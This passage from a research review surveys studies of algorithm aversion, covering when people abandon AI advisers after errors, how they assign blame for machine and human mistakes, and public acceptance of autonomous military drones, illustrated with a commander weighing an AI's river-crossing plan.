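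| *When Do People Abandon AI After Seeing It Err?* | Past error of the AI, the human or both | Which forecaster they preferred |

The form of feedback, the first column of differences, may explain the conflict over error size. Someone told that the AI's past error was 4 and the human's was 8 can compare two numbers, while someone who has watched 15 forecasts has to remember 30 errors, including cases where the human was more accurate, and may recall the model's worst error better than its average. This is a guess, since none of these experiments compared the two forms of feedback directly. If it is right, a commander who reads a yearly table of results would be less prone to aversion than one who experiences each failure.

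An all-or-nothing bet also magnifies small changes of opinion. If a person rates two forecasters almost equally, a slight loss of confidence in one can switch the whole bet, even if the weight the person gives its advice would fall by only a few points. Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it to about their level of confidence in the human, where a small change most easily switches a bet. The drop in bets on the model therefore does not show how much less people would have used it if they could have blended its forecasts with their own.

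Prahl suggests that the kind of task matters too. In tasks such as finding a hidden object in an image, people have tended to trust automated advice more than human advice at first, while in forecasting they have tended to favour human advice. He finds that in both kinds of task, people usually reduce their reliance on a machine's advice more than on a person's after an error.

### The appeal of a near-perfect forecast

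The 2015 studies showed that people moved away from a better forecaster, but did not fully explain why. In 2020, Dietvorst and Bharti offered an explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, based on nine studies with 4,820 people. They proposed that people's diminishing sensitivity to error makes the chance of a near-perfect forecast attractive.

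This can lead someone to choose a worse forecaster. Suppose that how bad an error feels equals the square root of its size. One forecaster is always off by 4 units, which feels like 2. Another is exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. Its average error is 6, which is 50% larger, but its errors feel like only 1.7 on average. Someone who feels errors this way will choose the second forecaster.

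Unpredictable situations make the problem worse. If a product sells either 0 or 10 units with equal probability, and nobody can tell which, a model that forecasts the average will predict 5 and always be off by 5. A person who guesses 10 will be exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The average error is the same, but if an error feels as bad as its square root, the guess feels better, averaging 1.6 against the model's 2.2. If the product always sold 10 units, the model would be perfect and the guesser would have no advantage.

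In one experiment that Chicago Booth describes, people would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. Because the experiment compared only models, with no human forecaster, a dislike of machines cannot explain this preference for variable performance.

The explanation fits the 2015 data only in part. In Study 1, people who had watched only the model expected it to come within 5 percentiles of the truth 28 percent of the time and themselves 33 percent, so betting on themselves made sense if they wanted a forecast that close. Judging by what the forecasts would have earned, the true rates were about 18 percent for the model and 14 percent for people. But people who had watched both forecasters expected 37 percent from the model and 32 percent from themselves, and were still much less likely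 to bet on the model than people who had not watched it. Because people in the airline task expected a larger number of perfect forecasts from the model than from themselves, Dietvorst and colleagues concluded at the time that hope for perfection could not be the main reason people avoided the model. However, the airline task was highly predictable, and the later explanation applies most strongly where prediction is hard.

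People may also hold the algorithm to a different standard. In another experiment, described in a second Chicago Booth article, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stayed with human forecasts even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. A commander who rejects a machine because one in five of its plans fails, without asking how many of the staff's plans fail, is making this mistake.

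### Watching a machine improve

If people reject algorithms partly because they think machines cannot learn, evidence of learning should reduce their aversion. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) tested this in a series of experiments with 905 people in Britain. In one, 195 people judged candidates for work in sales, law, logistics and tattoo design from graphs of their past performance. Half of the participants judged humans and half judged AI models. Some graphs were flat, for example at 7 out of 10, and others rose to the same final level, for example from 4 to 7.

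When performance stayed flat, people rated the human candidates about 0.8 points higher than the AI on a ten-point recommendation scale. When performance improved, the gap was only about 0.1 points. In an experiment with 391 people on tattoo design alone, the preference for humans was larger, at about 1.8 points with flat performance and 0.6 with improvement. In an earlier experiment with photographs of tattoos, people showed no clear preference for humans, and improvement did not significantly change the gap, though the trend was in the same direction. When Milczarski and colleagues pooled the three experiments, improvement reduced the preference for humans by about 0.8 points.

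Participants in these experiments rated imaginary candidates with no money at stake. They saw a line or a pair of pictures, and did not follow anyone's advice or suffer from its errors. The experiments show that improvement leads people to rate an AI more highly, but not whether it would keep them from dropping an adviser after a mistake that hurt them. An improving record is a reasonable ground for confidence, because an adviser's latest results are a better guide to its next recommendation than its oldest ones. A developer who fixed the flaw behind last week's river crossing and could show the results would give the commander useful evidence.

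### Letting people adjust the forecasts

People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast 20 high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Everyone knew that the model they could use was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely.

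The amount of control hardly mattered once people had some. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47 percent accepted a model that they could not change, compared with 71 percent when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5 and 68 percent with a limit of 2. On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed, moving them by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

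In the last experiment, 818 participants made ten forecasts with the model and then learned how large their errors had been. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. Only those who could make no adjustments became significantly less satisfied and less confident after seeing their errors, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than the others'. Before a second round, 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. People may forgive an error more easily when they helped make the forecast, or when they could have prevented the error.

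Adjustment can cost accuracy, because participants had no information that the model lacked and often made its forecasts worse. The average errors in the second round show how much:

| Method that people chose for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

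The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so small adjustments did not detectably reduce accuracy. Free adjustment added about 2 percentiles of error, and ignoring the model added about 6. People chose their own method, so these differences partly reflect who chose each one. In the first round, when the researchers assigned the method, free adjustment was also significantly less accurate than the unchanged model, and limited adjustment fell between them.

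Limiting how many forecasts people could change worked less well than limiting the size of their changes. In a version of the airline task with 1,040 people, 77 percent accepted the model when they could overrule ten of its forecasts, compared with 47 percent when they could change none. But the people who could overrule ten forecasts were no more accurate overall. Some of them changed the model's forecasts by a wide margin, and those who rejected the model forecast especially badly.

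The most recent test supported the idea that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. When people could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 percent when they could not. The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that could not adjust the forecasts, 110 in the group that could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 in the group that could use them as they liked. All three groups did worse than the model would have done alone.

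Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants how the model worked, using graphs of the effects of weather, hour and type of day. This made little difference, as 63.9 percent of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out a minor benefit. All participants knew the model's average error before choosing, but none had watched it forecast. The experiment therefore confirms the effect of adjustment but does not retest the 2015 finding about seeing an algorithm err.

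A limit on adjustments suits people who have no information beyond the model's inputs, but it would be a poor rule for people who do, because they may need to make large changes. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to computer forecasts reduced error and their small ones did not. A rule that allowed only small changes would have prevented the adjustments that helped.

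Some decisions also leave little room for small changes. A person can move a forecast by two percentiles and feel involved with almost no loss of accuracy. A commander could shift the river crossing by a few hundred metres or delay it by an hour, but even a short delay may give the enemy time to reach the far bank. If the machine recommends crossing and the staff recommends staying put, no small adjustment will reconcile the two recommendations.

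## Pooled studies of when people prefer humans or machines

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm that forecast better than a human, while Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Hundreds of other experiments comparing responses to humans and machines have also had mixed results. A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The scale is often Cohen's *d*, which is the average response to the machine minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation. If *d* = −0.21 and one random person rates a machine while another rates a human, the machine gets the higher rating about 44 percent of the time.

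Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found an average of −0.21 across 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. An effect size is the result of one comparison, so a single experiment can supply several. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from about 119,000 people to study how acceptance of AI changes as it becomes more "agentic", meaning able to decide and act by itself. Their average was −0.15, which they describe as a small and decreasing reluctance. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, studied customers dealing with robots, chatbots and algorithms, and found an average correlation of −.127, or about −0.26 in terms of *d*. The three teams searched much of the same literature, so their samples probably overlap and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

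Individual experiments vary widely around these averages. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the full results Zehnle and colleagues posted online, a new experiment of the same kind could plausibly find anything from −1.20, a very strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the machine. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about a third favour the machine.

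### What the pooled experiments measure

Most of these experiments measure what people think of an adviser they have never seen at work. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, 90 percent of the effect sizes come from experiments that presented the human and the machine only in text, and 88 percent from experiments that did not reward participants for choosing well. Only 7 of the 287 effect sizes in Li and colleagues' data come from real-world settings. These averages are therefore weak evidence of how people react to an error they have watched, as in the 2015 experiments. Most participants had no record of the adviser's performance to consider, whereas the commander at the river has a year of results and a recent failure.

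Many of the experiments also do not specify how good the machine is. Zehnle and colleagues could not classify its performance relative to the human's for 62.5 percent of the effect sizes, and a preference for the human in those cases is not necessarily algorithm aversion. Where they could classify performance, the average effect was −0.53 for machines that were worse than the human, −0.23 for machines that were equally good and −0.11 for machines that were better. The result for equally good machines is the clearest sign of aversion, since performance gave people no reason to prefer the human. The result for better machines is not statistically different from zero, but people who were indifferent between a human and a better machine would still be relying on the machine too little.

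### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why the results differ so much. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating someone as an individual. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 people. The average effect was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held, and −0.50 elsewhere.

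MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because they want a personal approach, even though AI does these at least as well as people. They also prefer a human to run an experiment with human participants, a task that needs little personal treatment but that AI has not proved able to do.

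The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four possible combinations. These are the averages after the researchers removed eight outliers:

| | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Weighting the four averages by the number of effect sizes behind each gives a rough overall effect of −0.23, close to Zehnle and colleagues' figure. Aversion appears when either condition is unmet and is no stronger when both are. The pattern held when Qin and colleagues divided the groups at the median ratings and when they dropped lower-quality studies. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some findings and not others, gave mixed results for the three groups that favoured humans.

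Coders hired for the meta-analysis, rather than the original participants, rated capability and personal treatment. The results therefore show which kinds of task attract a preference for AI, but not that changing one person's opinion of an AI would change that person's choice. Li and colleagues offer some evidence of such an effect for capability. They found that acceptance was about half a standard deviation higher when an experiment presented the AI as more capable than humans, after allowing for the experiments' other features.

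A commander might see a river crossing as an impersonal problem and welcome a capable machine, while the soldiers who have to cross may want a human to have weighed their lives. MIT Sloan describes a similar split in hiring, where a recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants may find it very personal.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in 2019 that people were more averse to algorithms in subjective tasks that need human insight than in objective ones, according to the summary in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). This distinction made little difference across the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues pooled. The average was −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Logg and colleagues had also found algorithm appreciation in matters of taste.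 How capable the machine seems probably predicts people's preferences better than whether the task is subjective.

### The human alternative and the machine's role

The preference for humans depends heavily on whether the human is an expert. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.27 when the alternative to the machine was an expert and 0.01 when it was not. This helps explain the appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, since their participants mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary people. A commander compares the machine with a professional staff, which is the less favourable comparison for the machine.

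Acceptance also depends on the machine's role. Li and colleagues found that people were about a third of a standard deviation less willing to accept an AI that carries out a task itself than one that only advises. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for AI with limited autonomy. An AI strategist that leaves the decision to the commander should therefore meet less resistance than a system that orders the crossing itself.

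Results for robots conflict. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots, at −0.83, compared with −0.24 for AI labelled an algorithm, but the robot figure rests on only 13 effect sizes. Gelbrich and colleagues, with 264 effect sizes, also found that customers responded worse to robots than to chatbots and algorithms. Qin and colleagues instead found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms.

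### Stated attitudes and actual choices

The meta-analyses also disagree about whether people's choices match their attitudes. Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers thought less of machines than of human staff but behaved almost the same towards both. The average correlations for behaviour, such as choosing an agent or buying from a firm, were between −0.04 and −0.01. Li and colleagues found similar averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17), but once they controlled for other differences between the experiments, acceptance of machines was significantly lower in behaviour than in attitudes. Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.14 for behavioural outcomes and −0.23 for other outcomes, but the difference was not significant.

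The conflict comes partly from definitions. Li and colleagues count an intention to use AI as behaviour, while Gelbrich and colleagues treat intentions separately and found clearly negative averages for them. Only 92 of the 943 effect sizes in Gelbrich and colleagues' data measure behaviour, so the near-zero figures are also imprecise. Buying something from a chatbot also differs from following its advice. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a meta-analysis of generative AI found that people rated human and AI content about equally when only judging it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, which is closer to the commander's position.

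A commander sees the machine's plan and the staff's plan side by side, which could favor the staff. Zehnle and colleagues found a stronger preference for the human when the same participants judged both (−0.38) than when separate groups judged one each (−0.19), although Li and colleagues found no such difference. But a commander also has a strong interest in being right, which could favor the machine. Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was about a third of a standard deviation higher when participants could earn extra rewards.

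### Advice where harm is possible

People do seem to prefer humans more strongly when mistakes could cause harm, but the pooled evidence for this is modest. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the others, a difference that falls short of statistical significance (p = .11). Their averages by field show a larger spread:

| Field | Effect sizes | Average *d* |
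|---|---|---|
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | 55 | −0.19 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Legal matters and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Transportation | 7 | −0.80 |

The table has no row for military advice. Military advice resembles operations and management in its methods and public safety in what can go wrong, so the table doesn't clearly predict how people would respond to it. Healthcare is near the overall average even though errors there can kill, which suggests that danger alone does not determine how people respond.

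Fields such as courts and warehouses differ in more than their stakes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes. An experiment can vary the stakes alone. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) framed decisions as having more or less serious consequences. People avoided the algorithm more often when the consequences were more serious. The researchers call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion because it lowers the chance of success in very important decisions.

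The kind of harm matters as well. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI in tasks that involve moral judgement or sensitive personal data, but no significant difference when the outcome affected people other than the user. That result comes from only 33 effect sizes, so it is weak evidence about decisions that put other people's lives at risk. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) separates the risks that customers face. The machine's disadvantage in perceived competence shrank from −0.17 to −0.06 on a standardised scale when a task carried a risk of poor performance, but grew from −0.14 to −0.42 when customers risked losing status in front of bystanders. These are customers' impressions of service staff and machines in places such as hotel lobbies, but they suggest that being watched may increase a preference for humans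 even if the risk of a bad result does not.

Gelbrich and colleagues also found that the preference for humans was weaker when the outcome was unfavourable to the customer. An unfavourable outcome, such as a refused loan, may be the correct decision, so this finding is not evidence that people forgive machine errors.

### Change over time

The preference for humans has weakened in the published experiments. Zehnle and colleagues grouped their effect sizes by date and by type of response, where "judgements" means opinions about matters such as performance and competence:

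| Period | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent period, people judged machines to be about as competent as humans but still favoured humans in their feelings and behaviour. The early figures are uncertain because only 43 of the 440 effect sizes date from before 2015. Li and colleagues found an upward trend of 0.02 a year after allowing for the type of AI, task and experiment. At that rate, an average of −0.15 would take seven to eight years to reach zero. Gelbrich and colleagues found that the reluctance also shrank over time for chatbots and algorithms, but not for robots.

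None of this shows that using AI makes people like it more. The trend compares different people in different experiments, and the machines have also improved, so people may have noticed that the advice is better. Qin and colleagues found more aversion in countries with higher internet use and education, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity reduces it. The articles that Zehnle and colleagues pooled also end in 2023, too early to include many people who use AI systems every day. In a newer review, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) still found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average, across 468 effect sizes.

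### Attempts to reduce aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments that tried to make people less averse to algorithms. The average improvement was 0.23, about as large as the average reluctance that Zehnle and colleagues found, but the two figures come from different experiments and do not simply cancel out. They sorted the interventions into those aimed at the person, the algorithm and the setting in which the two interact. Changing the setting worked best, with an average improvement of 0.55. They recommend further tests of two promising methods: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

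Reducing aversion helps only if the algorithm deserves more trust than it gets. A commander who learns that many other officers found the adviser useful has some evidence of its quality, if those officers checked its results. Describing the river crossing as a more objective problem gives the commander no evidence about the adviser, and would make a bad recommendation as attractive as a good one.

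## Scenario studies comparing blame for machine and human errors

A commander may fear more blame for following the machine than for following the staff. Whether that fear is justified depends on how people judge human and machine errors. Researchers test this with scenario studies, in which participants read about an event and judge it. The researchers randomly assign some participants to read that a person made an error and others to read that an algorithm made the same error, then compare the judgments.

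Scenario studies support the common claim that people judge machine errors more harshly than human ones for some reactions and contradict it for others. People can find a machine's error less acceptable than a person's and still blame the machine less. The result also depends on who is being judged, since a machine's involvement can lower the blame on an institution while raising the blame on the person who used the machine.

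### Reactions to the machine

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, asked British, Irish and American participants to read about John, who had applied for a job or a mortgage. Either a human or an algorithm rejected him by mistake. The 709 people in the main analysis gave their reactions on scales from 1 to 5:

| Reaction | Human erred | Algorithm erred |
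|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative feelings about the consequences | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame for the decision-maker | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| The decision-maker is accountable | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| The decision-maker needs training or improvement | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| The company should fire the person or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

Participants blamed the algorithm less and held it less accountable, but they also forgave it less and found its error less acceptable. The gaps in blame and accountability were larger than the gaps in acceptance and negative feelings. The largest gap, in the bottom row, compares unequal penalties, since firing John's recruiter takes away someone's livelihood and dropping software does not. Even so, it suggests that an army might drop an AI adviser after an error but keep a staff officer who made the same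 error, even though people would blame the officer more.

How badly the error hurt John made almost no difference to these gaps, and neither did the choice between a job and a mortgage.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies that compared dealing with a machine, such as a chatbot or a robot, with dealing with a human who performed equally well. People held the machine less responsible for outcomes, a medium-sized effect, but trusted it about as much as the human. Participants dealt with the machine themselves or imagined doing so, whereas most of the blame after a military failure comes from people who had no part in it.

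In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022), participants were observers who read about 18 kinds of wrongdoing, such as a referee making bad calls to help a favourite team, with either a human or a robot in the role. They were more likely to say that the robot had done nothing wrong than the human, and they blamed robots less than humans for every type of violation tested, from causing harm to betraying a group.

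People do not always go easier on the machine, however. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by Hidalgo and colleagues, statistically analyses dozens of experiments comparing Americans' reactions to the same actions by humans and machines. It reports that people judge a machine mainly by the harm it does, but judge a human by both harm and intention. According to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, these two factors multiply, so harm counts heavily against a human only when people also see an intention behind it.

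This can reverse the usual pattern, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people rate the harm from an ambush at 8 out of 10 and give a machine half of that, 4, as their judgement. For a human, they multiply the harm by an intention score between 0 and 1. A staff officer who made an honest mistake, with an intention score of 0.2, gets 1.6, a milder judgement than the machine's. A staff officer who knowingly sacrificed the unit, with a score of 0.9, gets 7.2. Nobody meant last week's river crossing to end in an ambush, so on this account people would judge the machine more harshly than a human who had given the same advice.

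People judge discrimination differently from other errors because they suspect a motive. In results from the same research, summarised by the World Economic Forum (2021), people rated biased decisions in hiring and university admissions as slightly more harmful and less moral when humans made them than when machines did. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested the idea in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022). More than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to the blog post *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. They were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Bigman and colleagues had predicted this because they reasoned that a machine seems to have no motive to be prejudiced. In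 keeping with that reasoning, participants were more outraged by an algorithm if male programmers at a company known for sexism had written it.

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) complicates that explanation. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. This result comes from a conference poster, so it carries less weight than the eight earlier studies, but it shows that people do not always regard machines as free of motives.

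### Blame for the person who works with the machine

Results for a machine acting alone do not transfer directly to a commander who gets advice from a machine but makes the final decision. The closest civilian parallel is a car that a human and a machine drive together. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes that killed a pedestrian. A main driver steered and a backup driver could step in, and either one could be a human or a machine. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

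In some versions, only the backup driver made a mistake, swerving into the pedestrian after the main driver had been steering safely. In the first experiment, people rated the backup driver about 64 points higher than the main driver. Whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other versions the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, and people blamed the human more than the machine. The size of the gap varied greatly across the five experiments:

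| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions of crashes | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions of crashes | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Crashes that killed five people when the car could have hit one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

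Experiments 4 and 5 used the same kind of article, so the drop from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably reflects differences between the participants. The national sample represents the public better, and its participants blamed the human only slightly more than the machine. This difference was fairly consistent, appearing in 33 of the sample's 40 demographic groups.

The gap arose mostly because a human's presence reduced the blame on the machine. In the second experiment, people gave a fully automated car 75.6 points of blame. A machine driving with a human backup got 59.5, and a machine backing up a human driver got 48.5.

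A commander who approves a machine's bad plan resembles the human backup driver who fails to step in, and one who wrongly overrides a good plan resembles the backup who swerves. The estimates from the second experiment imply that people gave the human about 68 points for failing to correct the machine and about 82 for wrongly overriding it, which would make overriding the riskier choice for the commander. But the driver who overrode the machine hit someone by turning the wheel, whereas a commander who overrides the machine's plan to cross the river stays put. People may blame a harmful delay less than a harmful action, and they may never learn that the crossing would have worked.

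Comparing a human's blame with a machine's also doesn't show whether people are blamed more for working with a machine than with another person, which matters to the commander. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with about 1,800 people. A two-member team handling loans at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member was at fault. One member was always human, and the other was either an AI or a second human.

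People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was a person. The gap was 14.2 points for serious harm and 11.1 for a filing error. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the human. In one experiment they took 55.6 points of responsibility when they worked with an AI and 45.3 when they worked with a person. The researchers did not publish their predictions and methods of analysis in advance, and all four experiments were about bank loans. If the result also holds for military decisions, a commander would share less of the blame with a machine adviser than with a human colleague.

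Dong and Bocian reported in 2024 that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. A commander may therefore blame the machine for an error that the public blames on the commander.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that breaking a norm increased blame about equally for humans and machines. Their three studies, with 628 people, used situations including driving, medicine and military decisions, in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the third study, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

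Meier and colleagues and Awad and colleagues agree about cases in which only one party errs. Their results differ on whether people favour the machine in other cases, possibly because one driver in the car scenarios had the job of correcting the other, and people may hold a human to that duty more strictly than a machine. A study with 628 participants could also easily miss a gap as small as the one in the national sample.

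Blame also depends, up to a point, on how much the machine decided for itself. In Carro and Lagnado's scenario about hacked bank accounts, an AI that chose hacking on its own drew more blame than one that followed orders, but blame was no higher when the AI also set the goal (73.2 points) than when it chose only the means (73.7).

Carro and Lagnado's survey of earlier research gives more examples of conflicting results. In some studies of automated cars, people blamed the human less than the system. In an agricultural scenario, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. In healthcare, they blamed humans and machines about equally.

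### Blame for the company or the armed force

Institutions seem to benefit when a machine makes the error. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) hypothesises that customers react less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, causes harm. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that the experiments supported this, although the leniency depends on the type of algorithm and on whether the task is subjective or involves interaction with the customer. Customers also reacted less negatively when the company said it used technology to supervise the algorithm. The article advises companies not to publicise human supervision after a failure, even though such supervision may be the better way to fix the algorithm.

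That advice raises a problem for armed forces, which often reassure the public by promising that a human will always check the machine. If soldiers die anyway, the promise may bring more blame on the institution, because it implies that a person could have prevented the deaths. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned consumers and brands.

Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by an employee. People also gave the company less credit when its algorithm reduced gender inequality than when its employees did. Renier and colleagues found that people were about equally willing to keep using the company that had wrongly rejected John, with averages of 2.80 after an algorithm's error and 2.83 after a human's.

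A company might shift more of the blame to its machine by presenting it as a person. Joo tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), using three studies based partly on real incidents, such as an AI that left resident doctors out of a vaccine programme. In the first study, 180 people divided 100 percent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each additional point on a seven-point scale of how much mind they saw in the AI, participants on average assigned 3.8 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3.0 fewer to the company.

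Joo then had 101 participants read about either a plain algorithm that showed violent videos to a three-year-old or "Tony", an AI that could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Those who read about Tony assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to the company, though both differences were only just significant, on a lenient test. In another experiment, 163 people rated each party separately, so the shares did not have to add up to 100 percent. A human-like AI got more blame, but the company got no less. In all three studies, the AI received less blame than the humans and the company.

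The evidence that a company can use its AI as a scapegoat is therefore weak, and it depends on how researchers ask about blame. When shares of blame must add up to 100 percent, any increase in the AI's share reduces someone else's. Rating each party's blame separately is closer to an inquiry that can find several people fully at fault.

Developers can also draw blame. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story about hacked accounts, participants saw the developer as a strong cause of the theft and assigned a smaller causal role to the user, but not to the AI. If the public judges military failures the same way, a commander would benefit from an inquiry that closely examines the company that built the system.

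### Blame when soldiers and drones kill

Only a few studies of blame use military scenarios. Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) compared a human pilot, an AI and an autonomous drone facing a decision about a lethal strike. According to Maninger and Shank, people blamed humans more than automated drones for cancelling a strike that superiors had approved, because the humans had gone against their chain of command and people did not see the drones as owing the same obedience.

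This case differs from the river case because the commander would defy only a machine, while the pilot defied superiors. But if headquarters had already endorsed the machine's plan, overriding it would amount to defying headquarters, and this experiment suggests that people would judge it that way.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much of the task the machine did by itself and asked about support for military force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone operator after a mistake killed civilians. The more autonomous the machine, the less people blamed the operator. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was, but they felt less of the kind of trust they would place in a person.

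This is compatible with what Nyilasy and colleagues found in the bank, where a human teammate of an AI took on extra responsibility, because the two experiments varied different things. In the bank, the human had as much say in the decision with an AI as with a colleague, while the drone operator had less say as the machine took over more of the work. A commander who makes the final decision is closer to the bank employee. On the evidence of both experiments, an officer would be blamed less for civilian deaths when using a weapon that decides by itself than when using an AI adviser that leaves the choice to a human.

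### What the public will accept

Governments also have to consider whether the public will tolerate a military machine before any failure occurs. In the most direct test, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to choose between two weapons in a scenario about a United Nations operation against the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander could strike a training camp with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot chooses the target, or with an autonomous drone, which chooses its own target. The researchers varied what people learned about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

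| What participants learned about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Same for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly lower with the autonomous drone | about 60% |
| Much lower with the autonomous drone | about 66% |

The last three figures follow from the odds ratios the researchers report. Most participants preferred the autonomous drone when it had a small advantage in accuracy, and a larger advantage made no significant further difference. About a third still preferred the human pilot when the drone was much less likely to hit civilians.

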